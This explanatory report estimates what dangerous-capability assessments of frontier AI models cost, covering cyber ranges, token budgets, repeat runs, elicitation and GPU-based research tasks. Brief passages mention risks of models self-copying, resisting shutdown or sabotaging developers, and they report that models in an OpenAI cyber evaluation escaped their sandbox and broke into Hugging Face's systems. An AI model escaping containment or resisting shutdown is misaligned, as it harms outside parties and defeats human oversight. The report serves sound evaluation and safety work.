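# What it costs to assess frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

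## What is a dangerous capability assessment, and what has to be paid for?

A dangerous capability assessment is one or more tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause or enable severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Developers run these assessments on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and third-party evaluators, which are organisations other than the model's developer, also run them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which ChatGPT's maker OpenAI tests its models, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

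The cost of an assessment depends first on what the evaluators want to know. An ordinary benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, measures whether a model can do a task. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities must also measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A model may explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but the explanation brings a person with no centrifuges and no fissile material hardly any nearer to a bomb.

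### What evaluators look for

In biology and chemistry, the main worry is whom a model might help. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The higher rating, "Critical", applies if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also separates known weapons from novel ones. Its threshold for novel weapons is a model that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

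Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and a model may carry one out alone. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High threshold is to automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal.

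The thresholds for automated AI research describe a company's own workforce. OpenAI sets its High threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic looks for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. No single test shows whether a model has reached either company's threshold, so evaluators use proxies, such as research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted.

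Autonomous action is the least settled domain. It covers models that could pursue a long attack without direction, copy themselves and resist shutdown, or sabotage the company that uses them. OpenAI lists the first two among its "research categories", which it studies but has not yet set formal thresholds for. Anthropic has a threshold for systems with enough access and skill to make serious sabotage plausible.

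Assessment results inform decisions about safeguards and release. Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High, and while it is still developing a model rated Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that by 1 September the company had confirmed the rating, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and decided to open its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. The lost weeks also cost money, but that cost resulted from the assessment's findings and should be counted separately from the cost of the assessment itself.

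### Four methods, in rough order of cost

Question sets are the cheapest method. The model answers a fixed list of questions on a subject such as virology or chemical safety, and software usually marks the answers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), describes their main use as comparison. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than one the developer has already judged safe to release, testing may stop. But the questions are only indirectly connected to real harm. They also saturate. Once the best models all score near the top, the test can no longer distinguish between them or rule out a dangerous capability.

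Agentic tasks cost more, because the model takes many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. In cybersecurity, evaluators started with capture-the-flag tasks, small exercises in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then moved to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model attempts a whole attack. One AISI range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

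A run is one attempt by one model at this range. During the run the model reads and writes tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens, a maximum called the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures, and could easily have mistaken a shortage of test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task) for a lack of skill.

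A model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. The scaffold might pass the model's commands to a command line and return the output. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that, for its long cyber tests, the institute added a tool that compresses the record of earlier steps, because a long attack produces more text than a model can process at once. Improving the scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation also includes better prompts, larger budgets and often a version of the model modified to refuse less, because a real attacker might find a way around the refusals.

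Evaluators then need something to compare the result with, such as a human baseline, which records how well and how quickly skilled people do the same tasks. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, but it does not report timing experts on the range. A proper baseline requires paying experts to take the test, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that their results depend on their time allowance, incentives and access to outside resources. The estimate still helps somewhat in interpreting the scores. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had become the first to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

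Red-teaming comes next, in which experts work with the model directly and follow up whatever looks promising. In OpenAI's assessment of Astra, expert-led work against a hardened browser and operating system found previously unknown flaws and working attacks. Those attacks are close to the wording of the Critical threshold, unlike a perfect score on a public benchmark of known flaws. Red-teaming requires paying for the time of experts, who are scarce and have other work.

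Trials with human participants are usually the most expensive method. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do. The design suits biology, where the threshold concerns what a novice can achieve with help. The result can depend on how the trial is designed, though. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, while a 153-participant trial in a real laboratory found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Writing a protocol is further removed from making an actual weapon than laboratory work is. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than for every model.

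The ranking is rough because a good cyber range may cost more to build than a short round of expert probing, even if each run on it is cheap.

### The cost formula

One sum covers all four methods:

> Cost of assessing one model = its share of fixed costs + (tasks × repeats × settings × cost per run) + staff and expert hours + any human trial

An evaluator pays fixed costs once, to create a test, and marginal costs each time another model takes it. Zero Energy, a harder cyber range from AISI, shows how large the difference can be. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The median successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage.

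A model's share of the fixed cost is the cost of building the test divided by the number of models that take it while it is still informative. The number of models is hard to know in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. It can still show that a weaker model falls short, but it can no longer rank the strongest models, so the next assessment at the frontier needs a new range and the fixed cost must be paid again.

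The part in brackets covers computing. Tasks are the separate problems in the test. A cyber range counts as one very long task, while AISI's comparison of open and closed models used 70 short ones.

Evaluators need to repeat tests because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a model's true chance of finishing The Last Ones were 30%, in line with the 3 successes in 10 runs that AISI observed. A single run would fail 70% of the time, and three runs would all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Ten runs would all fail only about 3% of the time, so they would almost always show that the model has the ability. But ten runs are far too few to measure how reliable the ability is, since 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval).

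Settings are the conditions under which the evaluator repeats the whole exercise, such as another scaffold or a version of the model without safeguards. Each new setting can double or triple the number of runs. Testing several token budgets adds fewer runs, because the evaluator can see from the record of a 100-million-token run how far the model had got after 10 million.

Under AISI's published settings, ten runs of The Last Ones could use at most 1 billion tokens, at 100 million per run. The 70 short tasks could use at most 875 million, at five runs per task and 2.5 million tokens per run. AISI does not report these totals; they come from multiplying its settings. Actual use is lower when runs end early.

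The cost of a run is mostly the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token, plus any paid tools and any second model that grades the work. In *StealthBench* (2026), an academic benchmark of how stealthily models attack, grading by three other models added about 18% to the cost of each run. Published figures usually leave out some costs. The dollar totals in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending agents, cover model use and paid lookups, but not servers, data storage or the time analysts spend reviewing results.

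Staff and expert hours include the time spent on that review, on elicitation and red-teaming, and finally on judging what the scores mean. The last term, the cost of a human trial, is zero for most models but may well be the largest item when a trial is run.

### List price, internal cost and calendar time

Dollar figures for computing are nearly always based on list prices, the rates that providers advertise to customers. AISI used list prices to compare models on The Last Ones, but noted that its actual costs for the open models might differ because it ran them through other suppliers. An outside evaluator who buys ordinary access pays roughly the list price, unless the developer grants free use.

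A developer testing its own model pays for chips, electricity and the people who run them rather than for tokens, and it gives up whatever else those chips would have done. If the chips would have stood idle, the internal cost is probably well below list price, which normally includes a margin. If the company is short of chips, every hour of testing displaces paying customers or research, and the true cost rises towards list price or beyond it. Developers rarely publish enough to show which case applies, so list price is a stand-in for their costs and should be labelled as one.

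An assessment also takes calendar time, which more money can only partly reduce. Constantin says AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. The model solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. Runs of that length would have taken more than a week one after another, so AISI must have had several going at once. More computing power allows more simultaneous runs, but it does little to shorten each one, and it doesn't speed up an expert who needs a week to think or volunteers who are learning laboratory technique. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons based on automated benchmarks take days. Testing for specific dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first results are worrying. Even a cheap test is of little use if its results arrive after the release decision, so an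 evaluator may reasonably pay more to get them earlier.

### Why most published figures come from general benchmarks

Most public dollar figures are for general benchmarks of coding, mathematics or knowledge. Outsiders often run these benchmarks and buy access at list price, so they have a bill to publish, and they have little reason to hide the tasks. Dangerous capability tests are commonly private because publishing them could help an attacker or let the answers leak into the training data of later models. OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent browser flaws for Astra because it feared contamination of the public version. A developer that tests its own model on its own chips may also never draw up a bill.

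Some findings from general benchmarks also apply to dangerous capability assessments. The cost of running a model is still the number of tokens multiplied by their price. The effect of larger budgets seems to carry over in part. AISI found that raising token budgets from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%, a pattern similar to the one in its cyber tests. But on a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. More computing appears to help most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and a cost curve from software tasks is a poor guide to the cost of testing biological advice.

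The price of a general benchmark run helps estimate one term of the formula, the cost per run, but almost nothing else. Someone comparing products can accept a typical score at a modest budget, whereas an evaluator trying to rule out a danger needs a score near the model's maximum, and so pays for larger budgets and more elicitation. Containment also adds to the cost. CSIS recounts how, in July 2026, models taking an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A coding benchmark seldom needs containment to prevent that, or experts to judge whether a working exploit would matter in the real world.

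## How much does the computing for one assessment cost?

The best public evidence comes from a study that AISI published in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models. The two organisations suspected that evaluators were stopping their runs too early. Each tested frontier models from November 2025 and earlier on part of its own private collection of cyber tasks, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run. Irregular instead allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result.

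A single run was cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few harder ones. Both organisations reported their own costs, for models that were new in late 2025.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates on AISI's tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points.

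Under that pattern, costs rise much faster than success rates. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per run. If 50 million tokens cost $60, the top of AISI's range, 1.25 billion would cost $1,500.

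AISI and Irregular did enough runs to show the effect, but too few to estimate true success rates precisely. They also tested only cyber tasks. AISI cites results from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, which suggest that raising the budget may not keep improving results on all software engineering work.

### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success to help evaluators decide when to stop. It is the total cost of all attempts at a task divided by the number that succeed. It is also a rough estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

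As a hypothetical example, suppose tokens cost $1 per million and an evaluator makes ten runs at one task. Each run ends when it succeeds or reaches its budget. With a large enough budget, two runs would succeed after 8 million tokens, three after 15 million and one after 40 million. The other four would never succeed.

| Token budget per run | Successes in ten runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
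|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | $50 | no successes |
| 10 million | 2 | $96 | $48 |
| 20 million | 5 | $161 | $32 |
| 50 million | 6 | $301 | $50 |

At 5 million tokens, the evaluator has spent $50 without a success. A larger budget lets promising runs finish, so the cost per success falls. Beyond 20 million tokens, the cost per success rises again because most of the extra money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult challenges.

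AISI suggests that an evaluator can avoid overspending by finding the budget where cost per success is lowest. That seems right for estimating what an attack costs, but less convincing for ruling one out. In the example, an evaluator who stops at 20 million tokens never sees the run that succeeds at 40 million, and if that were the only success on a task, the recorded score would be zero. Finding the low point also costs money, because it requires paying for some runs that go well past it.

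### From one run to a full set of tasks

AISI's publications don't give the total computing cost of one assessment, but they contain enough information to estimate it. By July 2026, AISI's full set of narrow cyber tests had 96 tasks, each covering a specific skill. In April, AISI ran its harder tasks five times each on Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 50 million tokens per run. If it ran every task five times at the March average of $10 per run, the full set would cost 96 × 5 × $10 = $4,800. The 70-task subset that AISI uses for historical comparisons would cost $3,500.

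These inputs come from three different AISI publications and are not fully consistent. The $10 is an average over only some of the tasks. In April AISI gave its easier tasks only 2.5 million tokens per run, which would lower the cost, while a newer and more expensive model could raise it. In July AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, on tasks that both models solved every time. These figures do little to resolve the uncertainty, because AISI does not say whether a task's cost covers one attempt or all five.

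More repeats and more settings multiply the estimate, as these calculations for the 96 tasks show:

| Runs per task | Settings | Total runs | At the $10 average | At the $60 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 480 | $4,800 | $28,800 |
| 10 | 1 | 960 | $9,600 | $57,600 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,440 | $14,400 | $86,400 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,880 | $28,800 | $172,800 |

At March's costs, no evaluator would reach the right-hand column, because a model finishes the easy tasks early. A set of only hard tasks would come closer.

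The right number of repeats depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. With five runs of each task, the 480 runs estimate the average success rate on the set to within about 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence), but they are much weaker evidence about any single task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 10%, there is a 59% chance that all five runs will fail (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and 29 runs of all 96 tasks would cost $27,840 at the same average cost per run.

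Some task sets are larger than AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 258 tasks, made up of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, 10 long attack scenarios and 22 narrower challenges. Irregular gives neither the cost nor the number of runs. If each task were run five times at $20 per run, the top of Irregular's March average range for most hard challenges, the total would be $25,800. At $100 per run, it would be $129,000.

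The true figure could well be near the upper end. None of the 226 challenges contains a planted flaw, and GPT-6 Astra solved only 86 of them. Unsolved challenges are usually expensive because the model keeps working until it ends the attempt or its budget runs out.

### Runs on a cyber range

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones costs roughly $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. Evaluators can't save money by switching to a cheaper model, because they have to pay for the model they are assessing.

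The most recent figures come from Zero Energy, a test whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, about twice as much as a full-length run of The Last Ones with Opus. For the older GPT-6 Astra, Constantin gives a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. The GPT-6.2 Astra run that made the headlines was the fastest of 12. It took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

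Multiplying the medians by the number of completed runs gives a rough total of $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra's 11. The test AISI meant to run would probably have cost more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network also had no security team watching it. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which would double the number of runs if it keeps the same number of repeats for each.

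These totals also leave out the failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that the model might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Spending on a run stops when the model succeeds, but after a failure the evaluator has to decide whether to pay for another attempt with a larger budget. The cost of showing that a model can't do something therefore has no natural limit.

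### Why a token budget does not fix the price

A budget of 100 million tokens limits the cost only loosely, because providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Output, the text a model writes, costs the most. Input, the text it reads, costs less, and cached input, which the provider has recently processed and kept, costs the least. At each step, an agent rereads much of the record of its earlier steps, so cached input can make up most of the tokens in a long run.

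The price of a token depends heavily on its type. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) gave OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 as $10 per million tokens of input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those rates, 100 million tokens would cost $100 if they were all cached input and $5,000 if they were all output. A published token count is therefore a poor guide to cost unless the evaluator also publishes how many tokens were of each type.

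Prices also change from one model to the next. On 18 November, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the newer model at $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. If AISI used list prices for both models on Zero Energy, cheaper tokens alone would have cut the cost of a run by between 20% and 60%, depending on the mix of input, cached input and output tokens. The median cost fell by 61%. The price cut could therefore explain anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the saving, with the rest coming from the newer model needing fewer tokens.

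### A comparison with general agent benchmarks

General agent benchmarks offer a check on these estimates. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article from April, collects many of their costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

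HAL cost an average of $1.84 per run, less than a fifth of AISI's $10 average. It cost about $4,400 per model, close to the $4,800 estimated above for AISI's cyber tasks. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because HAL made about 2,400 mostly short runs per model, while the cyber estimate assumes 480 long ones. Still, both kinds of testing cost a few thousand dollars per model when evaluators keep repeats and settings to a minimum.

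HAL's total is based on token prices that are already out of date. Hugging Face illustrates the range of those prices with Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and Opus 4.1 cost nearly twice as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra did in November 2026.

The choice of scaffold can affect cost as much as the choice of model. Exgentic, a project that compared agent configurations, spent $22,000 and found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks. Spending more does not guarantee a better score. On one web navigation benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while an agent using GPT-5 and a different scaffold cost $171 and completed 42%. HAL's researchers also found that asking models to reason for longer lowered accuracy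 in most of their runs.

That last finding differs from AISI's results, where more tokens kept helping, but the two measure different things. AISI gave a model more room to act, test an exploit and try again, whereas a higher reasoning setting makes the model think more before each step. An evaluator who wants to see the most a model can do has to try several configurations and pay for all of them.

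HAL ran each combination of model and benchmark once. Hugging Face estimates that getting a statistically credible result would take eight runs of each, raising the total from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. One run can be misleading. On a customer service benchmark, performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

The 25% figure matters to a company buying a customer service agent, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities usually needs to know how often the model succeeds at least once, because an attacker can keep trying. The eight runs cost the same for either measure.

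Technical faults also raise the cost. HAL's researchers found errors in the test environment in roughly 40% of runs on two of their benchmarks. If an evaluator had to repeat every affected run, and the repeats failed just as often, the cost would rise by two-thirds. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, an infrastructure fault cut short one of the 12 runs.

### Tests that need their own GPUs

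In some tests the model has to train other models, so the evaluator pays for graphics processors (GPUs) as well as tokens. These tests resemble the research engineering tasks used as proxies for automated AI research. OpenAI's MLE-bench benchmark, for example, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent gets 24 hours on one Nvidia A10 GPU for each competition, so a single pass takes 24 × 75 = 1,800 GPU-hours.

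Hugging Face prices those hours at $1.50 each, or $2,700 in total. Including the tokens for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, it estimates that one pass costs about $5,500. Three passes with each of six models would cost close to $100,000. These estimates are based on published usage, not actual bills.

Cheaper tokens reduce only part of this cost. On one pass, o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million, which cost the other $2,800 or so. At the November 2026 list price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the same tokens would cost about $1,600 before any discount for cached input, but the GPU bill would still be $2,700. A newer model would probably use a different number of tokens, but the evaluator pays for the GPU by the hour either way.

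METR's RE-Bench, a smaller example, has seven research engineering problems, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six H100s, which are much more powerful Nvidia GPUs. One pass takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours, which costs $140 to $840 at Hugging Face's prices. Five passes would therefore cost at most $4,200 in GPU time. Tests of this kind become expensive when they involve many problems, long time limits or several models.

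Marking can also be expensive. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has more than 8,000 marking criteria. With OpenAI's o1, the attempts cost about $400 per paper in model usage, or $8,000 for all 20. Marking by a small model, o3-mini, added $66 per paper. Marking by o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is twice as much as the attempts.

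### Which parts of the bill are large?

Question sets cost very little to run. Suppose an evaluator asks GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 biology questions, and for each one the model reads 500 tokens and writes 5,000, including its reasoning. At the November list price, one pass would cost about $204, and ten would cost about $2,000. The token counts are assumptions, but even if they were five times too low, one pass would cost only about $1,000.

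The computing cost of a single round of agentic cyber testing is also modest. Based on the figures above, running AISI's 96 narrow tasks five times each, The Last Ones ten times and Zero Energy twelve times would cost about $7,700. This total combines costs from different models and dates, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Testing under three settings instead of one would raise it to about $23,000.

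The large costs come from repeats, failed runs at high budgets, and GPU time on long research tasks. They grow fastest when a model is close to a threshold. An evaluator can stop early if the model succeeds at once, but needs more runs, bigger budgets and another scaffold if it gets two-thirds of the way through an attack.

Elicitation costs are the hardest to find, because published costs per run generally cover only the final test, not the trial runs before it. At the March average cost per run, a team that tried ten versions of a scaffold, running each version five times on each of AISI's 96 tasks, would spend $48,000 before starting the final test.

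## How do computing costs change with longer tasks and newer models?

Three trends affect computing costs. Longer tasks need more tokens. Newer models keep making progress at budgets where older ones stalled, so evaluators have a reason to run them for longer. The price of any given level of ability also falls quickly, but this helps people who want to use that ability more than it helps evaluators, who have to test the next model.

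### How many tokens does a longer task need?

In mid-2026, AISI compared the time skilled people need to complete a task with the number of tokens AI agents need, using 211 software engineering tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. For each task, it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens across all models in its data, so failed or needlessly long runs don't affect the result.

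The number of tokens follows a power law:

> tokens = constant × (human time)^b

AISI puts the exponent b between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times longer needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 ≈ 5 and 10^1 = 10).

In AISI's own illustration of the law, token use rises much faster than that. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which implies an exponent of 1.7. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week implies nearly 1.9. The illustration fits the law only if "thousands" is read generously. With an exponent of 1, a billion tokens for the week would mean about 400,000 for the minute, which could still be described as thousands. With an exponent of 0.7, the minute would take more than 4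 million tokens, which is too many to fit that description.

The exponent is provisional. AISI labels both it and the illustration as forthcoming work, and neither appears in the main text of the technical paper its researchers have published on test-time compute. The exponent is also a minimum, because it describes the cheapest successful run on each task, while evaluators pay for ordinary runs.

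AISI's results on time horizons suggest how much more an ordinary run might need. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. An 80% horizon requires the model to succeed four times out of five, whereas the power law counts one lucky run as a success. At the current frontier, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the estimated 80% horizon on cyber tasks about 7-fold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget therefore grew roughly as the horizon to the power of 1.5. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range, an exponent of about 1.7. If those rates continued, a tenfold longer horizon would take 35 to 47 times the budget.

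To convert these exponents into dollars, we start with The Last Ones, the 20-hour cyber range that no model completed on less than 30 million tokens. At the $0.85 per million tokens implied by AISI's estimate for Claude Opus, 30 million tokens cost about $25. The table extrapolates from that figure to cyber ranges 10 and 100 times longer. All of these costs are calculated rather than reported.

| Exponent | One run of a 200-hour task | One run of a 2,000-hour task |
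|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 150 million tokens, $130 | 750 million tokens, $640 |
| 1.0 | 300 million tokens, $255 | 3 billion tokens, $2,550 |
| 1.5 | 950 million tokens, $810 | 30 billion tokens, $25,500 |

Ten runs of a 200-hour range would cost between $1,300 and $8,100, which most evaluators could afford. At 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, ten runs would cost between $6,400 and $255,000, depending on the exponent.

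The little evidence on very long tasks suggests that they may use more tokens than extrapolation would predict. AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, for work that would take an engineer weeks. Even if token use grew with task length raised to the power of 1.5, a 100-hour task would use only about 335 million. The model may have used far more than it needed, though.

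The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time. The study measured difficulty rather than token use, but it is a reason to doubt that a single exponent holds across the whole range. AISI also reports wide variation around its trend, which it has tested only in software and cyber tasks.

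### Newer models get more out of a large budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by AISI researchers, shows where larger token budgets help. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five general benchmarks. They let each model use 5 to 30 million tokens per run, summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and submit answers repeatedly. They also reused AISI's data from capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

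| Benchmark | Usual maximum budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

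The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

Question sets are otherwise the cheapest kind of test, but the gain on Humanity's Last Exam means that an evaluator who wants a model's best possible score on hard questions can't assume the computing is almost free. The exam's questions need no tools, yet models kept improving as the budget grew to millions of tokens, especially when the researchers told them whether each answer was right. A budget of 5 million tokens is about 900 times the 5,500 per question assumed above for a biology question set. Actual use would be much lower, because nearly all unsolved attempts ended when the model began to repeat itself.

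All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the limit of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved mostly by solving new tasks and by solving the same tasks more consistently. Token use fell on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, with one of the largest drops on the cyber tasks, so repeating an old cyber test may well get cheaper with each generation of models. Costs rise when an evaluator adds the harder tasks that the new model can now solve, since those tend to need more tokens.

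*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the largest token budget that still helps has increased over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. AISI agrees that the useful budget is growing but finds that newer models also gain more from the same increase. Either way, the evaluator has to buy more tokens to see where a new model stops improving.

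A token limit that is too low also makes progress look slower than it is. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower limit was also 4.7 months over the past year, it was about three months at the higher limit.

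Some evaluators still have a reason to keep the lower limit. METR quotes AISI as saying that, without the 2.5-million cap, success rates become too high to calculate a time horizon. Larger budgets therefore make evaluations saturate sooner as well as cost more.

### Can many short runs replace one long one?

Short runs would be easier to manage than one long run, and an evaluator could do them all at once. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The short runs raised the score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse. Splitting the budget helps when starting over is more useful than continuing, but it hurts when a task has many steps that build on one another, as a cyberattack usually does.

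Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that evaluators will have to keep raising the token limit for a single run. The full evaluation they describe takes five runs of each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of 26.75 billion tokens. That is about 30 times the limit for AISI's 70 short tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, mostly because the limit per run is higher.

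Beyond some length, extending a single run is probably no longer the best use of money. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the quality of agents' solutions improved between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best adds 400 points. Agents kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets every agent gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that stage, spending the additional tokens on fresh attempts would have improved results more than continuing the same run. Evaluators can't know in advance where that stage begins for a new model, so they have to pay for some very long runs to find out.

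### Why the same ability gets cheaper while testing gets dearer

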